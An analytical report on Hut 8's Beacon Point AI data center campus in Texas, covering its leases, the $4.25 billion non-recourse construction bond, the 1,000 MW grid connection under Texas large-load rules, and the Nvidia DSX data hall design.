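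Genoot told analysts that Hut 8 does not plan its sites around a single customer and pointed to American Bitcoin as another source of demand. That was a sensible precaution when Beacon Point was land with a power connection, but it helps little once Hut 8 has spent billions on data halls. Bitcoin miners need cheap power and simple sheds, and would never pay $125 per kilowatt per month.

### Early signs of trouble

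A missed rent payment would be a late warning. Several things should show up earlier:

- Nvidia's $20 billion of leases for third parties could shrink in its quarterly accounts before the rent has started. If it drops by about half and no guarantee of similar size appears, Nvidia may have handed over one phase and obtained a release.
- Nvidia could move the expected start of these leases beyond January 2029, which would point to late construction.
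- Hut 8 could stop calling the tenant "high-investment-grade", or start to describe the rent as backed by such a company instead of owed by it.
- Lambda could fail to raise money or delay its chip orders. Since Lambda is to install the equipment, its troubles would appear well before Anthropic's contract ends.
- Anthropic could cut back or renegotiate other computing contracts. According to Hürriyet Daily News, it signed at least $135 billion of them between January and the start of September 2026.
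- Nvidia could withdraw from supporting AI cloud companies. It denied in August that it had paused one such program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. A real pause would not cancel a signed lease, but it would make a new user for empty halls harder to find.

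## Paying for construction with a $4.25 billion bond

Hut 8 must build Phase 1 before it can collect rent, and it did not have enough cash to pay for the construction. At the end of June 2026, it had about $234 million free to spend, according to its August earnings call (Hut 8, 2026). Its subsidiary Beacon Point DC LLC therefore borrowed $4.25 billion by selling a bond, which it plans to repay from the tenant's rent.

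Hut 8 (2026) announced the terms on June 4, and the sale closed on June 9. The bond pays 6.129% interest a year in half-yearly installments, with the last payment due on November 30, 2042. That rate was 1.65 percentage points above the yield on US Treasury bonds, the usual benchmark for lending with almost no risk of default. Moody's rates the bond Baa2.

### Who owes the money

In project finance, investors lend against the future income of one project instead of a company's whole business. Beacon Point DC exists to own Phase 1. Its lenders have first claim on nearly everything it owns, and its direct parent, Beacon Point Holding LLC, has also pledged its shares in Beacon Point DC to them. If Beacon Point DC stops paying, the lenders can use that pledge to take it over, including the lease and the building contracts. Control of the subsidiary is worth far more to them than the right to auction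 a half-finished building.

The debt is non-recourse, so the lenders cannot claim any Hut 8 assets beyond the project. If the subsidiary defaulted while owing $4 billion and the lenders could sell the project for only $3 billion, they would lose $1 billion. Hut 8 would lose the money it had put in and the future rent, but keep its other sites and its bitcoin.

The separation also protects the lenders from financial trouble at Hut 8. Sean Glennan, Hut 8's finance chief, calls the project subsidiaries "bankruptcy remote", meaning their legal structure should keep them out of any Hut 8 bankruptcy. Lenders would want this protection because Hut 8 lost $138 million on digital assets in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

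The borrowed money sits in project accounts, and Hut 8 may spend it only on construction, reserves and a few other specified purposes. At the end of June, Hut 8 held $6.8 billion of such restricted cash, mostly from this bond and an earlier one for River Bend. Only about 3% of the $7 billion of cash on its balance sheet was available to spend elsewhere.

Hut 8 sold the bond privately to large institutions, so the full offering document is not public. The announcements give the repayment dates but not the amounts, and they do not describe the conditions under which the subsidiary may pass surplus rent to Hut 8.

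### What the money buys

The bond pays for the six data halls, the substation, reserves for future debt payments, and the fees of the bond sale. The subsidiary borrowed about $12.1 million per megawatt of IT capacity, more than Genoot's construction cost estimate of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt.

Much of the difference goes on interest, about $260 million a year, due before there is enough rent to cover it. The first payment, about $124 million for slightly less than half a year, was due on November 30, 2026. If Hut 8 hands over the first hall at the end of September 2027 and another every two months, and the tenant starts paying for each hall on handover, the subsidiary will have owed $384 million in interest and collected about $15 million in rent by the end of November 2027. Over the next six months, rent and interest would be roughly equal, at about $130 million each. About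 $370 million of interest would therefore have to come from the reserves or from earnings on the unspent money.

Hut 8 reported $27.1 million of interest income for the second quarter from the unspent funds of both projects, which implies a yield of roughly 3.5% a year given when the two bond sales closed. Borrowing at 6.129% and earning 3.5% costs about $110 million a year on the full $4.25 billion. A bank construction loan would avoid most of this cost, because the borrower normally draws the money only as the builders need it. Glennan argues that having all the money from the start is worth the cost, since Hut 8 does not have to raise more with a building half finished. That seems a sensible trade for a company that has never delivered an AI data center.

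### Setting the rent against the debt payments

The subsidiary pays only interest until May 30, 2030, when it starts to repay the principal in 26 half-yearly installments. If interest and principal together came to the same amount each time, as in an ordinary home mortgage, each payment would be:

$4.25 billion × 0.030645 / (1 − 1.030645^−26) = $239.5 million

Here 0.030645 is half the yearly interest rate. The payments would total about $479 million a year, compared with rent of $559 million in the third lease year.

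The real schedule may differ from that illustration. Because the rent rises 3% a year, lenders could instead let the debt payments rise with it. The table compares the two patterns, assuming rent on the whole building starts at the beginning of December 2027. Cover is the rent divided by the debt payments.

| Lease year | Rent ($ million) | Level payments ($ million) | Cover | Payments rising 3% a year ($ million) | Cover |
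|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (interest only) | 543 | 260 | 2.08 | 260 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 559 | 479 | 1.17 | 409 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 687 | 479 | 1.43 | 503 | 1.37 |
| 15 | 797 | 479 | 1.66 | 583 | 1.37 |

Under either schedule, the subsidiary would repay the whole bond by November 2042. With level payments, it would pay its lenders about $7.1 billion in total, including $2.9 billion in interest.

The level schedule is tightest in the first year of repayments. If Hut 8 had still not delivered one of the six halls by then, rent would be about $466 million, less than the $479 million due. With rising payments, rent from five halls would cover that year's payment. Lenders worried about construction would probably have preferred rising payments, but they may have wanted their money back sooner.

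Until 2030, the margin between rent and debt payments is much wider. In the second lease year, rent would exceed interest by about $280 million. If the bond's terms let Hut 8 withdraw that surplus, it could recover a lot of cash before repaying any principal. If the terms require the subsidiary to save some of it, lenders would face less risk in the later years, but Hut 8 would wait longer for its cash.

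### Why the bond has a lower rating than the tenant

Bondholders depend on the tenant's credit but also face several other risks, which is why their bond is rated at least five steps lower.

The largest risk is that the tenant owes rent only if Hut 8 delivers a building that meets the terms of the lease. Genoot told analysts in May that S&P expected to raise its rating of the River Bend bond once construction was complete. River Bend is a different project, but S&P's view is good evidence that unfinished construction lowers the rating of this kind of bond.

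The bond also depends on one building and one lease. Beacon Point DC has no income besides the rent, and its debt payments would take most of that rent from 2030 onward. A company rated AA− can lose a customer or close a factory and still pay its lenders out of other income.

The Moody's paper *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing* describes how Moody's rated WULF Compute, another company that exists only to own data centers. Moody's looked at how durable and predictable the contracted income was, how well the contracts protected it, and what risks remained. It rated the company Ba2, a junk rating three steps below Beacon Point's. A long lease does not guarantee an investment-grade rating, so the contracts at Beacon Point must have satisfied Moody's on points outsiders cannot check, possibly including the assignment clause.

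In May, KBRA gave the same grade, BBB, to a $14 billion bond for a 974 MW campus in Michigan that Hut 8 has no part in. The tenant there is Oracle, whose own credit rating is well below AA−. The agencies use different methods, but the similar result suggests that Beacon Point's stronger tenant helped its rating less than one might expect. Construction risk and the amount of debt seem to hold the rating down.

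### Better terms than at River Bend

Hut 8 had used the same structure six weeks earlier, when it sold a bond to build its River Bend campus.

| | River Bend | Beacon Point Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Amount | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| IT capacity | 245 MW | 352 MW |
| Debt per MW of IT capacity | $13.3 million | $12.1 million |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
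| Margin over Treasuries | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Rating | BBB− (S&P and Fitch) | Baa2 (Moody's) |
| Interest-only period | About 2 years | About 4 years |

The interest rates are almost the same because Treasury yields rose between the two sales. The margin over Treasuries better reflects what investors thought of the project, and it fell by 0.2 points, which saves $8.5 million a year on $4.25 billion. The longer interest-only period probably matters more to Hut 8 because it gives the builders time to recover from a delay before repayments start.

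Some of the rating improvement may come from the choice of agency. S&P and Fitch rated River Bend, while Hut 8's announced rating for Beacon Point is from Moody's, so no single agency has publicly rated Beacon Point a step above River Bend. The lower margin is firmer evidence because investors lent their own money on those terms.

In June, Hut 8 called the bond the largest, highest-rated and most tightly priced investment-grade construction bond for a data center with a single sponsor, meaning one company behind the project. That category excludes the much larger Michigan bond, which has two sponsors. Milbank (2026), the law firm for both of Hut 8's bonds, says River Bend was the first single-sponsor data center project to reach this market. Milbank also describes both bonds as "high yield", a term that usually means junk, although both are investment grade.

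Hut 8 turned down other financing to use this structure at River Bend. According to Hut 8, it first discussed a bank loan covering about 85% of the project's cost, at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing that changes daily. A later offer covered 90% at 2.4 points above SOFR. The bond covered about 95% at a fixed rate. In return, Hut 8 agreed not to repay the River Bend bond early, so it cannot refinance at a lower rate if interest rates fall or the rating rises.

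### Does the project need more money from Hut 8?

Hut 8 says that the project is fully funded and that it does not expect to sell new shares to pay for it. Selling new shares would reduce existing shareholders' portion of the company. Hut 8 could still have to put in some of its own cash.

Hut 8's June announcement doesn't give the total cost of Phase 1 or the share the bond covers. Genoot's construction estimate and the interest calculated above provide the basis for a rough budget. This budget assumes that the construction estimate includes the substation, that the reserve holds six months of level debt payments, and that fees are 1.5% of the bond.

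| Item | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, at $9 million to $11 million per MW | 3,170 | 3,870 |
| Interest that rent does not cover | 370 | 370 |
| Reserve for debt payments | 240 | 240 |
| Fees | 60 | 60 |
| Interest earned on unspent money | −110 | −110 |
| Total | 3,730 | 4,430 |

The bond would leave more than $500 million to spare at the low end of Hut 8's range for construction costs, but would fall about $180 million short at the high end. Hut 8's claim is plausible as long as costs don't reach the upper end of that range.

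River Bend shows that $9 million to $11 million per megawatt is not the full cost of such a project. If $3.25 billion was 95% of its cost, the whole project costs about $3.4 billion, or $14 million per megawatt of IT capacity. Genoot had given the same range for River Bend, so costs that the range left out added at least $3 million per megawatt. At $14 million per megawatt, Phase 1 of Beacon Point would cost $4.9 billion, about $660 million more than the bond. That estimate is probably too high, because River Bend spreads its fixed costs over fewer megawatts and starts repaying principal sooner.

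Any contingency in the budget would cover the first part of a cost overrun. The contract with Jacobs determines how much of the rest the contractor pays. Genoot says that every partner has contractual delivery obligations, but an obligation to finish on time does not fix the price. The subsidiary owes the remainder, and its only money is the bond proceeds and what Hut 8 has put in.

At that point Hut 8 would be free to walk away, but it would have a strong reason not to. Discounted at the bond's interest rate, the base-term rent is worth about $6.1 billion when the lease starts, or $1.8 billion more than the debt, so it would make sense to spend another $400 million to keep the lease. A 10% overrun on a $3.9 billion building would cost nearly that much. Hut 8's free cash at the end of June would not have covered it, so the company would have to sell bitcoin, borrow more or issue shares. Hut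 8 lists possible dilution from issuing equity to finance new data centers among its risks.

Hut 8 may also have made promises that the word "non-recourse" does not cover. Glennan said in August that, ordinary business obligations aside, the parent owes nothing under the two bonds, but that does not rule out a guarantee to the tenant or a contractor. Lenders to unfinished projects also often ask the sponsor to guarantee completion. The place to look for such guarantees is under commitments and contingencies in the notes to Hut 8's accounts. A cash contribution to Beacon Point DC after June 2026 would suggest that the bond had not been enough.

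If construction costs less than planned, Hut 8 may receive the surplus. Genoot described such an arrangement at River Bend, where Hut 8 also recovered $184 million of its earlier spending on the day the bond closed.

### Has Hut 8 removed the refinancing risk?

Many construction loans last three to five years, after which the owner has to refinance at the market rate. If lenders no longer want to finance data centers by then, the owner can lose the building even though its tenant is still paying. Hut 8's claim is correct on this point, because the Beacon Point bond is fully amortizing, which means the subsidiary repays all of it in installments and doesn't have to refinance.

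Repayment is less secure at the end of the schedule. If the 15 years begin for the whole building when Hut 8 delivers the first hall, in the third quarter of 2027, the base term ends between July and September 2042, two to five months before the last bond payment. That payment would be about $240 million on the level schedule. If the lease ended on September 30, it would bring in about $266 million of rent after the May payment, just enough to cover the last one. If it ended on July 1, the rent would cover only about a quarter of the last payment, and the rest would have to come from the reserve.

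If each hall has its own 15-year term, rent from the later halls continues into 2043 and the difficulty disappears. The bond's final date is November 30, 2042, which suggests that lenders expected the 15-year base term to start around November 30, 2027 or later. Even so, the committed rent lasts little or no longer than the debt. Lenders usually prefer it to last longer, because that gives a project that has fallen behind time to catch up.

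If the base term begins on delivery, a building finished six months late would still bring in 15 years of rent, but the subsidiary would have to cover another $130 million of interest before the rent starts. The reserve is meant to cover that interest, but a long delay could use it up before the first repayment of principal.

Hut 8 could also bring back the refinancing risk that this bond avoids by later taking out a loan with a lump sum due at the end. This would be possible if the Beacon Point bond allows more debt once the building is complete, which Glennan listed as an advantage of the River Bend bond.

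### The money for Phase 2

The June bond pays only for Phase 1. On Hut 8's August call, three weeks after the company announced the second lease, Glennan said that two of its three projects under construction were fully financed, but the third, Phase 2, was not. He expected to borrow against the project's rent again, without recourse to Hut 8 where feasible, but he did not commit to copying the Phase 1 bond.

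Stephen Glagola, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, asked how Hut 8 would fund its share of the cost. Genoot answered that the company's balance sheet could support the equity an identical structure would need. So Hut 8 expects such a structure to require some of its own money, even if it sells no new shares.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a completed bond for Phase 2. Hut 8 said in its November results that it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", which could equally mean a general credit line or a loan for this building. The wait is not yet unusual, since River Bend also took more than four months to go from lease to bond, though Phase 1 of Beacon Point took only five weeks.

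The rent for Phase 2 is already fixed, so any increase in borrowing costs would reduce Hut 8's share. If Hut 8 issued a second $4.25 billion bond with the same repayment dates relative to the lease, an interest rate one percentage point higher would raise the equal annual payments from $479 million to $507 million. Debt service coverage in the third lease year would fall from 1.17 to 1.10, and lenders might lend less, leaving Hut 8 to fund the difference.

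Hut 8 also needs project-level funding for the lease it signed on December 1, and secwatch.observer reports that it again expects to issue no equity. That project is targeted for completion in the second quarter of 2027, a year before the first hall of Phase 2 is due. Until Phase 2 has its own financing, Hut 8 has to pay for early work and equipment deposits from corporate funds, which may run out well before the first hall is ready.

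## Getting 1,000 MW from the Texas grid

Hut 8 already owes interest on its Phase 1 debt, but the tenant cannot run any computers at the site until it has electricity. The connection is for 1,000 MW, which Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, equates to the peak use of about 250,000 Texas homes.

### How a large site gets connected

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that handles about 90% of the state's power demand. It balances supply and demand but owns no lines. AEP Texas, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, owns the lines that will serve Beacon Point and charges regulated rates for using them. Competing power plants generate the electricity, and companies called retail electric providers sell it to customers. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the rules.

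A new data center goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks the wires company for a connection of a certain size, shows that it controls the land and pays for a study.
2. Engineers model the grid with the new demand added, to find lines that would overload and places where the voltage would become unstable. ERCOT reviews the results.
3. The developer and the wires company sign an interconnection agreement, which sets the capacity, who builds what and who pays.
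4. The wires company extends or strengthens its lines, and the developer usually builds the substation.
5. ERCOT approves the energization, and the wires company switches on the connection. Demand then rises as the data halls open.

Hut 8 and AEP Texas have signed their agreement, but energization is still to come.

### What the 1,000 MW agreement secures

In July, Hut 8 described the contract as an interconnection agreement "for electric delivery service". It gives the campus enough delivery capacity for both phases, so Hut 8 did not have to request more before leasing the second.

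Room on the grid has become harder to get. In June 2026, the commission approved a system in which ERCOT studies large new projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Projects in later groups may wait years for new transmission lines, according to *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026). Utility Dive reports that applications for the next group should open in the summer of 2027. A developer who bought land near Beacon Point today would therefore be well behind Hut 8 in getting power.

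The agreement lets the site draw power from the grid, but it does not supply the electricity and cannot guarantee that the grid will have enough at every hour. Hut 8's announcements do not mention any compensation if AEP Texas finishes late, and utilities rarely accept liability for a customer's lost income.

### Who buys the electricity, and who pays for it

Large data centers in Texas, like other big customers, buy power from a retail electric provider, according to the Compute Law Blog. Some sellers also own power plants. NRG (2025), for example, told the commission that it is the parent company of both retail providers and generating companies.

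The tenant almost certainly pays for power at Beacon Point, because Hut 8 could not expect its net operating income to equal the rent if it paid the power bill itself. If Phase 1 drew 400 MW on average, it would use about 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, that energy would cost $175 million, a third of the first-year rent. A price rise of $20 per megawatt-hour would add another $70 million.

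Hut 8 has not said whether it or the tenant will sign the electricity supply contract. If the tenant signs, Hut 8 has no part in the payments. If Hut 8 signs and passes on the bill, it has to pay the supplier even when the tenant pays late, and the supplier may ask it for a deposit. The bill, about $15 million a month in this example, is manageable but would matter to a company with $234 million of free cash.

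A landlord that doesn't pay for the energy can still owe the tenant reliable power. When KBRA rated $3.25 billion of loans for data centers owned by QTS, another developer, it noted that the leases included service-level requirements for power. Such clauses commonly give the tenant a rent credit after an outage. If the Beacon Point leases contain one, the take-or-pay terms protect Hut 8's rent when the tenant leaves its computers idle, but not necessarily when the power fails.

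### Why 352 MW of computing needs 500 MW

Each phase has 1.42 MW of utility capacity for every megawatt of IT capacity. Cooling usually takes the largest share of the 148 MW in each phase that isn't for IT equipment.

Most of the time, the site won't use all of that 148 MW. A grid connection has to be large enough for the hour of highest demand in the year, such as a humid August afternoon on the Gulf Coast when the cooling system works hardest. It also has to allow for recharging the batteries after an interruption while the computers are running, and for switching between main and spare cooling units.

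Power usage effectiveness measures a site's average overhead as the total energy it uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a value of 1.2, which is plausible for a new building, Phase 1 would draw about 422 MW with every computer at full load, leaving a margin of 78 MW.

The original 224 MW design had far more margin, with a ratio of 2.23 to 1. Hut 8's redesign used that margin to support more computers, but the company cannot add as much capacity this way again. Its River Bend campus has a ratio of 1.35, based on the portfolio totals that Hut 8 published in July. At that ratio, 500 MW would support 371 MW of computers, only 19 MW more than the tenant has leased. If later generations of chips need much more power, the tenant will have to install fewer of them or wait for a larger connection.

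### The Texas rules for large loads

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 because data centers were asking for connections faster than the grid could grow. One worry was that utilities would build lines for projects that never opened and leave other customers with the cost. The bill took effect when the governor signed it on June 20, according to the Compute Law Blog. It told the Public Utility Commission to set standards for new or expanded connections at sites with more than 75 MW of demand, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Beacon Point's 1,000 MW is more than 13 times that threshold.

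The commission published its draft of the main rule in March 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* lists the proposed charges, which for a 1,000 MW site would be:

- a study fee of $300,000, plus any study costs above that amount
- financial security of $50 million, in cash or as a guarantee
- a nonrefundable interconnection fee of $50 million
- the full direct cost of the connection

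Developers would also have to disclose their backup generators, including the fuel, the limits on running hours and the time needed to reach full output.

The rule has taken longer than planned. Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* gave mid-2026 as the target for the final version, but as of July the commission expected to finish by December, according to BTW Media. Under the proposal, customers would start paying transmission charges once capacity is available, even if their buildings are not yet open. Hut 8 could therefore have to pay these charges at Beacon Point before it can pass them on, since a triple-net lease normally makes the tenant pay such costs only after the lease term begins.

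### Does Beacon Point fall under them?

The answer depends partly on when Hut 8 signed with AEP Texas, which it has not disclosed. Hut 8 said on May 6, 2026 that the agreement was already in place. Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* reports that in August 2025 Hut 8 announced an unnamed 1 GW site in Texas, very probably Beacon Point, as "under development". Hut 8 uses that label for sites where it is completing agreements for land, power or both, so the connection agreement may have come later. A date before June 20, 2025 is possible but unproven.

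Several of the rules have triggers other than the signing date:

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it apply to Beacon Point? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft fees and security deposit | The final rule's start date and its treatment of signed agreements | Probably not in full |
| Group studies by ERCOT | Whether ERCOT counts the project as already approved | Apparently exempt |
| Staying online during grid disturbances | ERCOT approval to energize on or after November 15, 2025 | Almost certainly |
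| Equipment for emergency disconnection | Connection after December 31, 2025 | Yes |
| Orders to run backup generators or cut demand | Backup for at least half of the site's demand | Depends on the generators |
| Sharing a site with an existing power plant | Such a plant on the site | No sign of one |

Even if the commission applied the draft to Beacon Point, a $50 million fee would be only about 0.3% of the rent due under the two leases.

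The group studies could do more harm, because ERCOT may give a project less power in the early years than its developer wants. According to Sharma Frank's account of the commission's debate, a lawyer for another Texas developer asked that ERCOT settle before July 10, 2026 whether his client's projects qualified as base load, the demand that ERCOT takes as given before it allocates the remaining capacity. Hut 8 did not mention the process when it announced the second lease on July 20. ERCOT does not plan to publish its transmission plan for Batch Zero until the fall of 2027. Hut 8's schedule makes sense only if ERCOT treats at least the first part of Beacon Point as already approved, and Bloomberg Law reported in May that the site was approved for up to 1 GW.

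### The cost of staying connected

The rule on grid disturbances could be expensive. Data centers protect their equipment by disconnecting from the grid within milliseconds of a voltage dip and switching to backup power. If several large sites do this together, the sudden loss of demand can force power plants offline too. Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy, which sells backup systems designed to prevent this, told Webb that losing 2.6 GW of demand at once could black out West Texas. The 1,000 MW planned for Beacon Point is more than a third of that.

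On July 9, 2026, the commission voted 5–0 to require new data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. ERCOT can have a site disconnected if the site doesn't comply. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group that includes bitcoin miners, estimates that compliance will cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, compliance for Phase 1 would cost $250 million to $500 million, which would use up most or all of the spare money in even the cheapest version of the construction budget.

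The real cost is probably lower. The council opposed the rule, and AI data centers normally have battery systems that many bitcoin mines lack. ERCOT had also proposed the requirements before the vote, so Hut 8 may already have included them in its design. If the tenant's servers need changes, the tenant may pay for them. Still, the vote came a month after the bond sale, so if Hut 8 raises its cost estimate for Phase 1, it would be reasonable to ask whether this rule contributed.

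### Disconnection in a grid emergency

ERCOT orders blackouts when demand threatens to exceed supply and nothing else has worked, as it did for several days in February 2021. Senate Bill 6 requires large sites connected after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during such a blackout. Beacon Point will connect in 2027 at the earliest, so the requirement applies whatever the date of its agreement.

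Sites with backup generators for at least half of their demand can receive an order earlier in an emergency. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may tell these sites, with reasonable notice, either to run their generators or to reduce demand (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025). A data center with enough generators could keep computing for as long as its fuel and air permits allowed. Without enough generators, the tenant would have to shut down computers.

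These emergencies should be rare, and a few hours offline would hardly affect a 15-year lease. The rent is at risk only if Hut 8 has promised a level of power supply without an exception for orders from the grid operator. The state could tighten the rules further. In August, after a directive from Governor Greg Abbott, Hut 8 (2026) publicly affirmed its commitment to responsible development.

### Is the connection on schedule?

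Hut 8 has said since May that first energization will be in the first quarter of 2027. On July 20 it said that this "remains on schedule" and that it had procured the critical equipment with long delivery times. That is the latest clear confirmation, because the summary of its November results mentions progress toward delivery but gives no date for power. A date from AEP Texas would be better evidence than Hut 8's own statement, because AEP has to finish the lines and switch them on.

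On the August earnings call (Hut 8, 2026), Genoot answered doubts about on-time delivery by saying that power delivery and construction run on a single schedule with conservative assumptions, and that Hut 8 has repeatedly energized industrial-scale sites. Hut 8 has about 700 MW of infrastructure serving American Bitcoin, and that experience is relevant because a substation works much the same way whether it feeds mining machines or AI chips.

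"Initial" energization may also mean much less than 1,000 MW. If the halls are equal in size, each needs about 83 MW of utility capacity. With a new hall every two months in each phase, the campus would need about 500 MW by mid-2028 and the full 1,000 MW only in spring 2029. AEP Texas could therefore meet the 2027 date with a partial connection and still delay Phase 2.

### What could delay it, and what a delay would cost

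Large connections often run late because transformers and high-voltage switches arrive late, or because the utility has to strengthen lines far from the site. Hut 8's procurement of equipment for its own substation reduces the first risk, but "procured" can mean ordered rather than delivered, and AEP Texas needs equipment too. Landowners can delay a new line, and a hurricane can divert crews to repairs elsewhere. ERCOT may also ask for more tests before it approves the connection, particularly under new rules on grid disturbances.

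The schedule has some slack because Hut 8 plans to deliver the first data hall three to nine months after energization. It needs part of that time to test the cooling and electrical systems under load, though generators could power some of the tests. A delay of a few weeks might not affect the tenant, but a delay of six months would almost certainly postpone the first rent.

The table shows the effect on Phase 1 if the delay pushes back every hall. It uses the earlier assumption of one hall every two months from the end of September 2027, with rent on each hall starting at handover. It excludes the 3% escalator.

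| Delay to every hall | Rent in 2027 ($ million) | Rent in 2028 ($ million) | Total by the end of 2028 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 410 | 439 |
| Three months | 0 | 307 | 307 |
| Six months | 0 | 183 | 183 |

The bond interest is due even if the grid connection is late. Hut 8 could also owe the tenant credits for late delivery and have no claim against AEP Texas for the late connection.

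The company's 2027 results would show little of this, because Phase 1 contributes little rent that year even if everything goes well. The effect would show in 2028, when analysts expect digital infrastructure to bring in $1.2 billion, more than 80% of Hut 8's revenue according to Verma and Mohanty. A six-month delay to Phase 1 would reduce that year's rent by $227 million, nearly a fifth of the $1.2 billion.

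## Designing and building the data halls

Hut 8 needs data halls ready when the power arrives. It is building them to DSX, Nvidia's reference design for very large AI data centers, which is a set of standard plans that each builder adapts to its own site. Nvidia (2026) released the version for its Vera Rubin generation of chips in March 2026. Version 2.0 of the facilities guide is dated August 19, more than three months after Hut 8 announced the first lease and a month after it said it had procured the critical equipment. Hut 8 hasn't said which version it is following.

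### What DSX specifies

Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes a site made of repeated blocks of racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers. Its example site, for about 250 MW of computing, has four halls, 1,536 racks and 110,592 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. In the same proportions, Phase 1's 352 MW would support about 2,160 racks and 156,000 GPUs. Its six halls would average 59 MW each, compared with roughly 60 MW in the example, so Hut 8's plan looks close to the template. But builders can choose which parts of DSX to adopt, so the DSX label doesn't show which features Beacon Point will have.

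**Rack power density** is the power one rack uses. A rack in an ordinary office data center might draw 10 kW. The overview gives a maximum of 198 kW to 330 kW per cabinet, depending on the model. Those figures are probably ceilings for the equipment that serves a cabinet, because the example site has only about 156 kW per rack, including cooling. In tests of Vera Rubin racks, Nvidia started from 136 kW each.

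**Liquid cooling** is necessary because air cannot carry away that much heat. As Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains, a mixture of water and glycol flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the chips. The mixture can enter at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. A coolant distribution unit passes the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to dry coolers, large outdoor radiators with fans.

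The high temperature saves electricity. Liquid at 55°C can release heat to the air on a 35°C Texas afternoon, while a system that needs water at 20°C would have to run refrigeration machines called chillers. DSX still includes chillers, and Nvidia warns that hot places may need them for a few days a year.

**Power distribution** starts at the substation, which lowers the voltage from more than 100 kilovolts to 34.5 kilovolts. Cables carry the power across the site at this voltage because a higher voltage needs less current, and therefore less copper, to deliver the same power. Transformers at the building reduce the voltage to 480 volts.

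DSX includes an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that takes over at once when the grid fails, for the network equipment but not for the GPUs. A larger site battery is optional. If Hut 8 follows DSX closely, it cannot count on the usual batteries to meet the Texas rule on staying connected through grid disturbances, which makes the cost of complying harder to estimate. The standby generators support the network and the cooling, so a standard DSX site would probably have backup for less than half of its demand and avoid ERCOT's early orders to run generators.

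**A digital twin** is a computer model of the building that engineers use to test its layout, wiring and cooling before anyone builds it. For example, they can simulate a pump failure and see which racks overheat. Jacobs has its own version, based on Nvidia's software. According to ENR's *Jacobs Expands EPCM Role With Hut 8's 1-GW Texas AI Campus*, Jacobs will use it at Beacon Point to simulate critical equipment during commissioning, the testing before handover. A good model can find design mistakes while they are cheap to fix, but it doesn't shorten delivery times for equipment such as transformers.

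### From 224 MW to 352 MW

Hut 8 first sized the Phase 1 building for the chips then in commercial use, which gave 224 MW of IT capacity. As DSX, which has much denser racks, neared release, Hut 8 redesigned the building for 352 MW, 57% more, "within the same land and utility footprint".

Denser racks add computing capacity without more floor space for racks, though they need larger pipes and more electrical equipment. A building with room for 2,000 racks holds 224 MW of computing if each rack uses 112 kW, and 352 MW if each uses 176 kW. Nvidia's figures are consistent with an increase of that size but don't confirm it. In the DSX overview, the maximum power of the higher-powered cabinet is 67% above that of the lower-powered one. In Nvidia's tests, however, a Vera Rubin rack's power use starts only 9% above that of a rack from the earlier GB200 generation.

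A rack that uses 57% more power needs 57% more from the grid, unless the site cuts the overhead from cooling and electrical losses. The table shows how much utility capacity each design would need at different levels of overhead.

| Basis for the overhead | Utility MW per IT MW | Needed for 224 MW | Needed for 352 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's example of a 100 MW site | 1.25 | 280 MW | 440 MW |
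| Siemens' design for DSX | 1.36 | 305 MW | 479 MW |
| Beacon Point after the redesign | 1.42 | 318 MW | 500 MW |
| Cooling takes 40% of all power | 1.67 | 373 MW | 587 MW |

The Siemens ratio comes from Panel Builder US's *Siemens and Partners Develop Reference Architecture Purpose-Built for NVIDIA AI Data Centers*, which gives 136 MW of facility capacity for 100 MW of computing. The last row uses the highest share that Nvidia gives for cooling in older data centers.

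The redesigned building is plausible, since 500 MW is slightly more than Siemens' design would need. The original is harder to explain, because even with old-fashioned cooling, its 224 MW of computers would have needed only about 373 MW. If Hut 8 had set aside 500 MW for that building, more than a quarter would have been spare, and better cooling would explain only part of the gain. Hut 8 may have kept the spare power for growth or as a reserve against equipment failures.

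Hut 8 may also never have meant the first building to have 500 MW. The "utility footprint" could be the 1,000 MW for the whole campus, which at today's ratio would support three buildings of 224 MW, or 672 MW in total. The campus now has two buildings with 704 MW in total. In that case, the redesign raised campus capacity by only 5% and mostly moved computing from a third building into the first two. The 57% figure would then greatly overstate the gain, though Hut 8 would still benefit because two buildings probably cost less than three and the rent would start sooner.

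Hut 8 says denser racks prompted the change. It has not published the utility capacity of the original design, the floor area of either version or the cost of the change. The original building's share of the 1,000 MW would answer most of the question.

Nvidia projects that MaxLPS, its system for sharing unused power between racks, can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. That would increase the number of chips per megawatt without adding megawatts. Since the tenant pays by the kilowatt, the tenant would keep that benefit and the rent Hut 8 receives would stay the same.

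### Who does what

Jacobs leads engineering, procurement and construction management (EPCM), which means it coordinates the design, the equipment purchases and the builders' work. ENR calls the contract sole-source, meaning Hut 8 chose Jacobs without competing bids. This saves time and keeps the team from River Bend together, but Hut 8 gave up a check on the price.

Vertiv, which works on the power and cooling systems, also sells prefabricated building blocks for DSX sites, though Hut 8 hasn't said whether it is buying them. Using them would reduce the skilled work needed on site.

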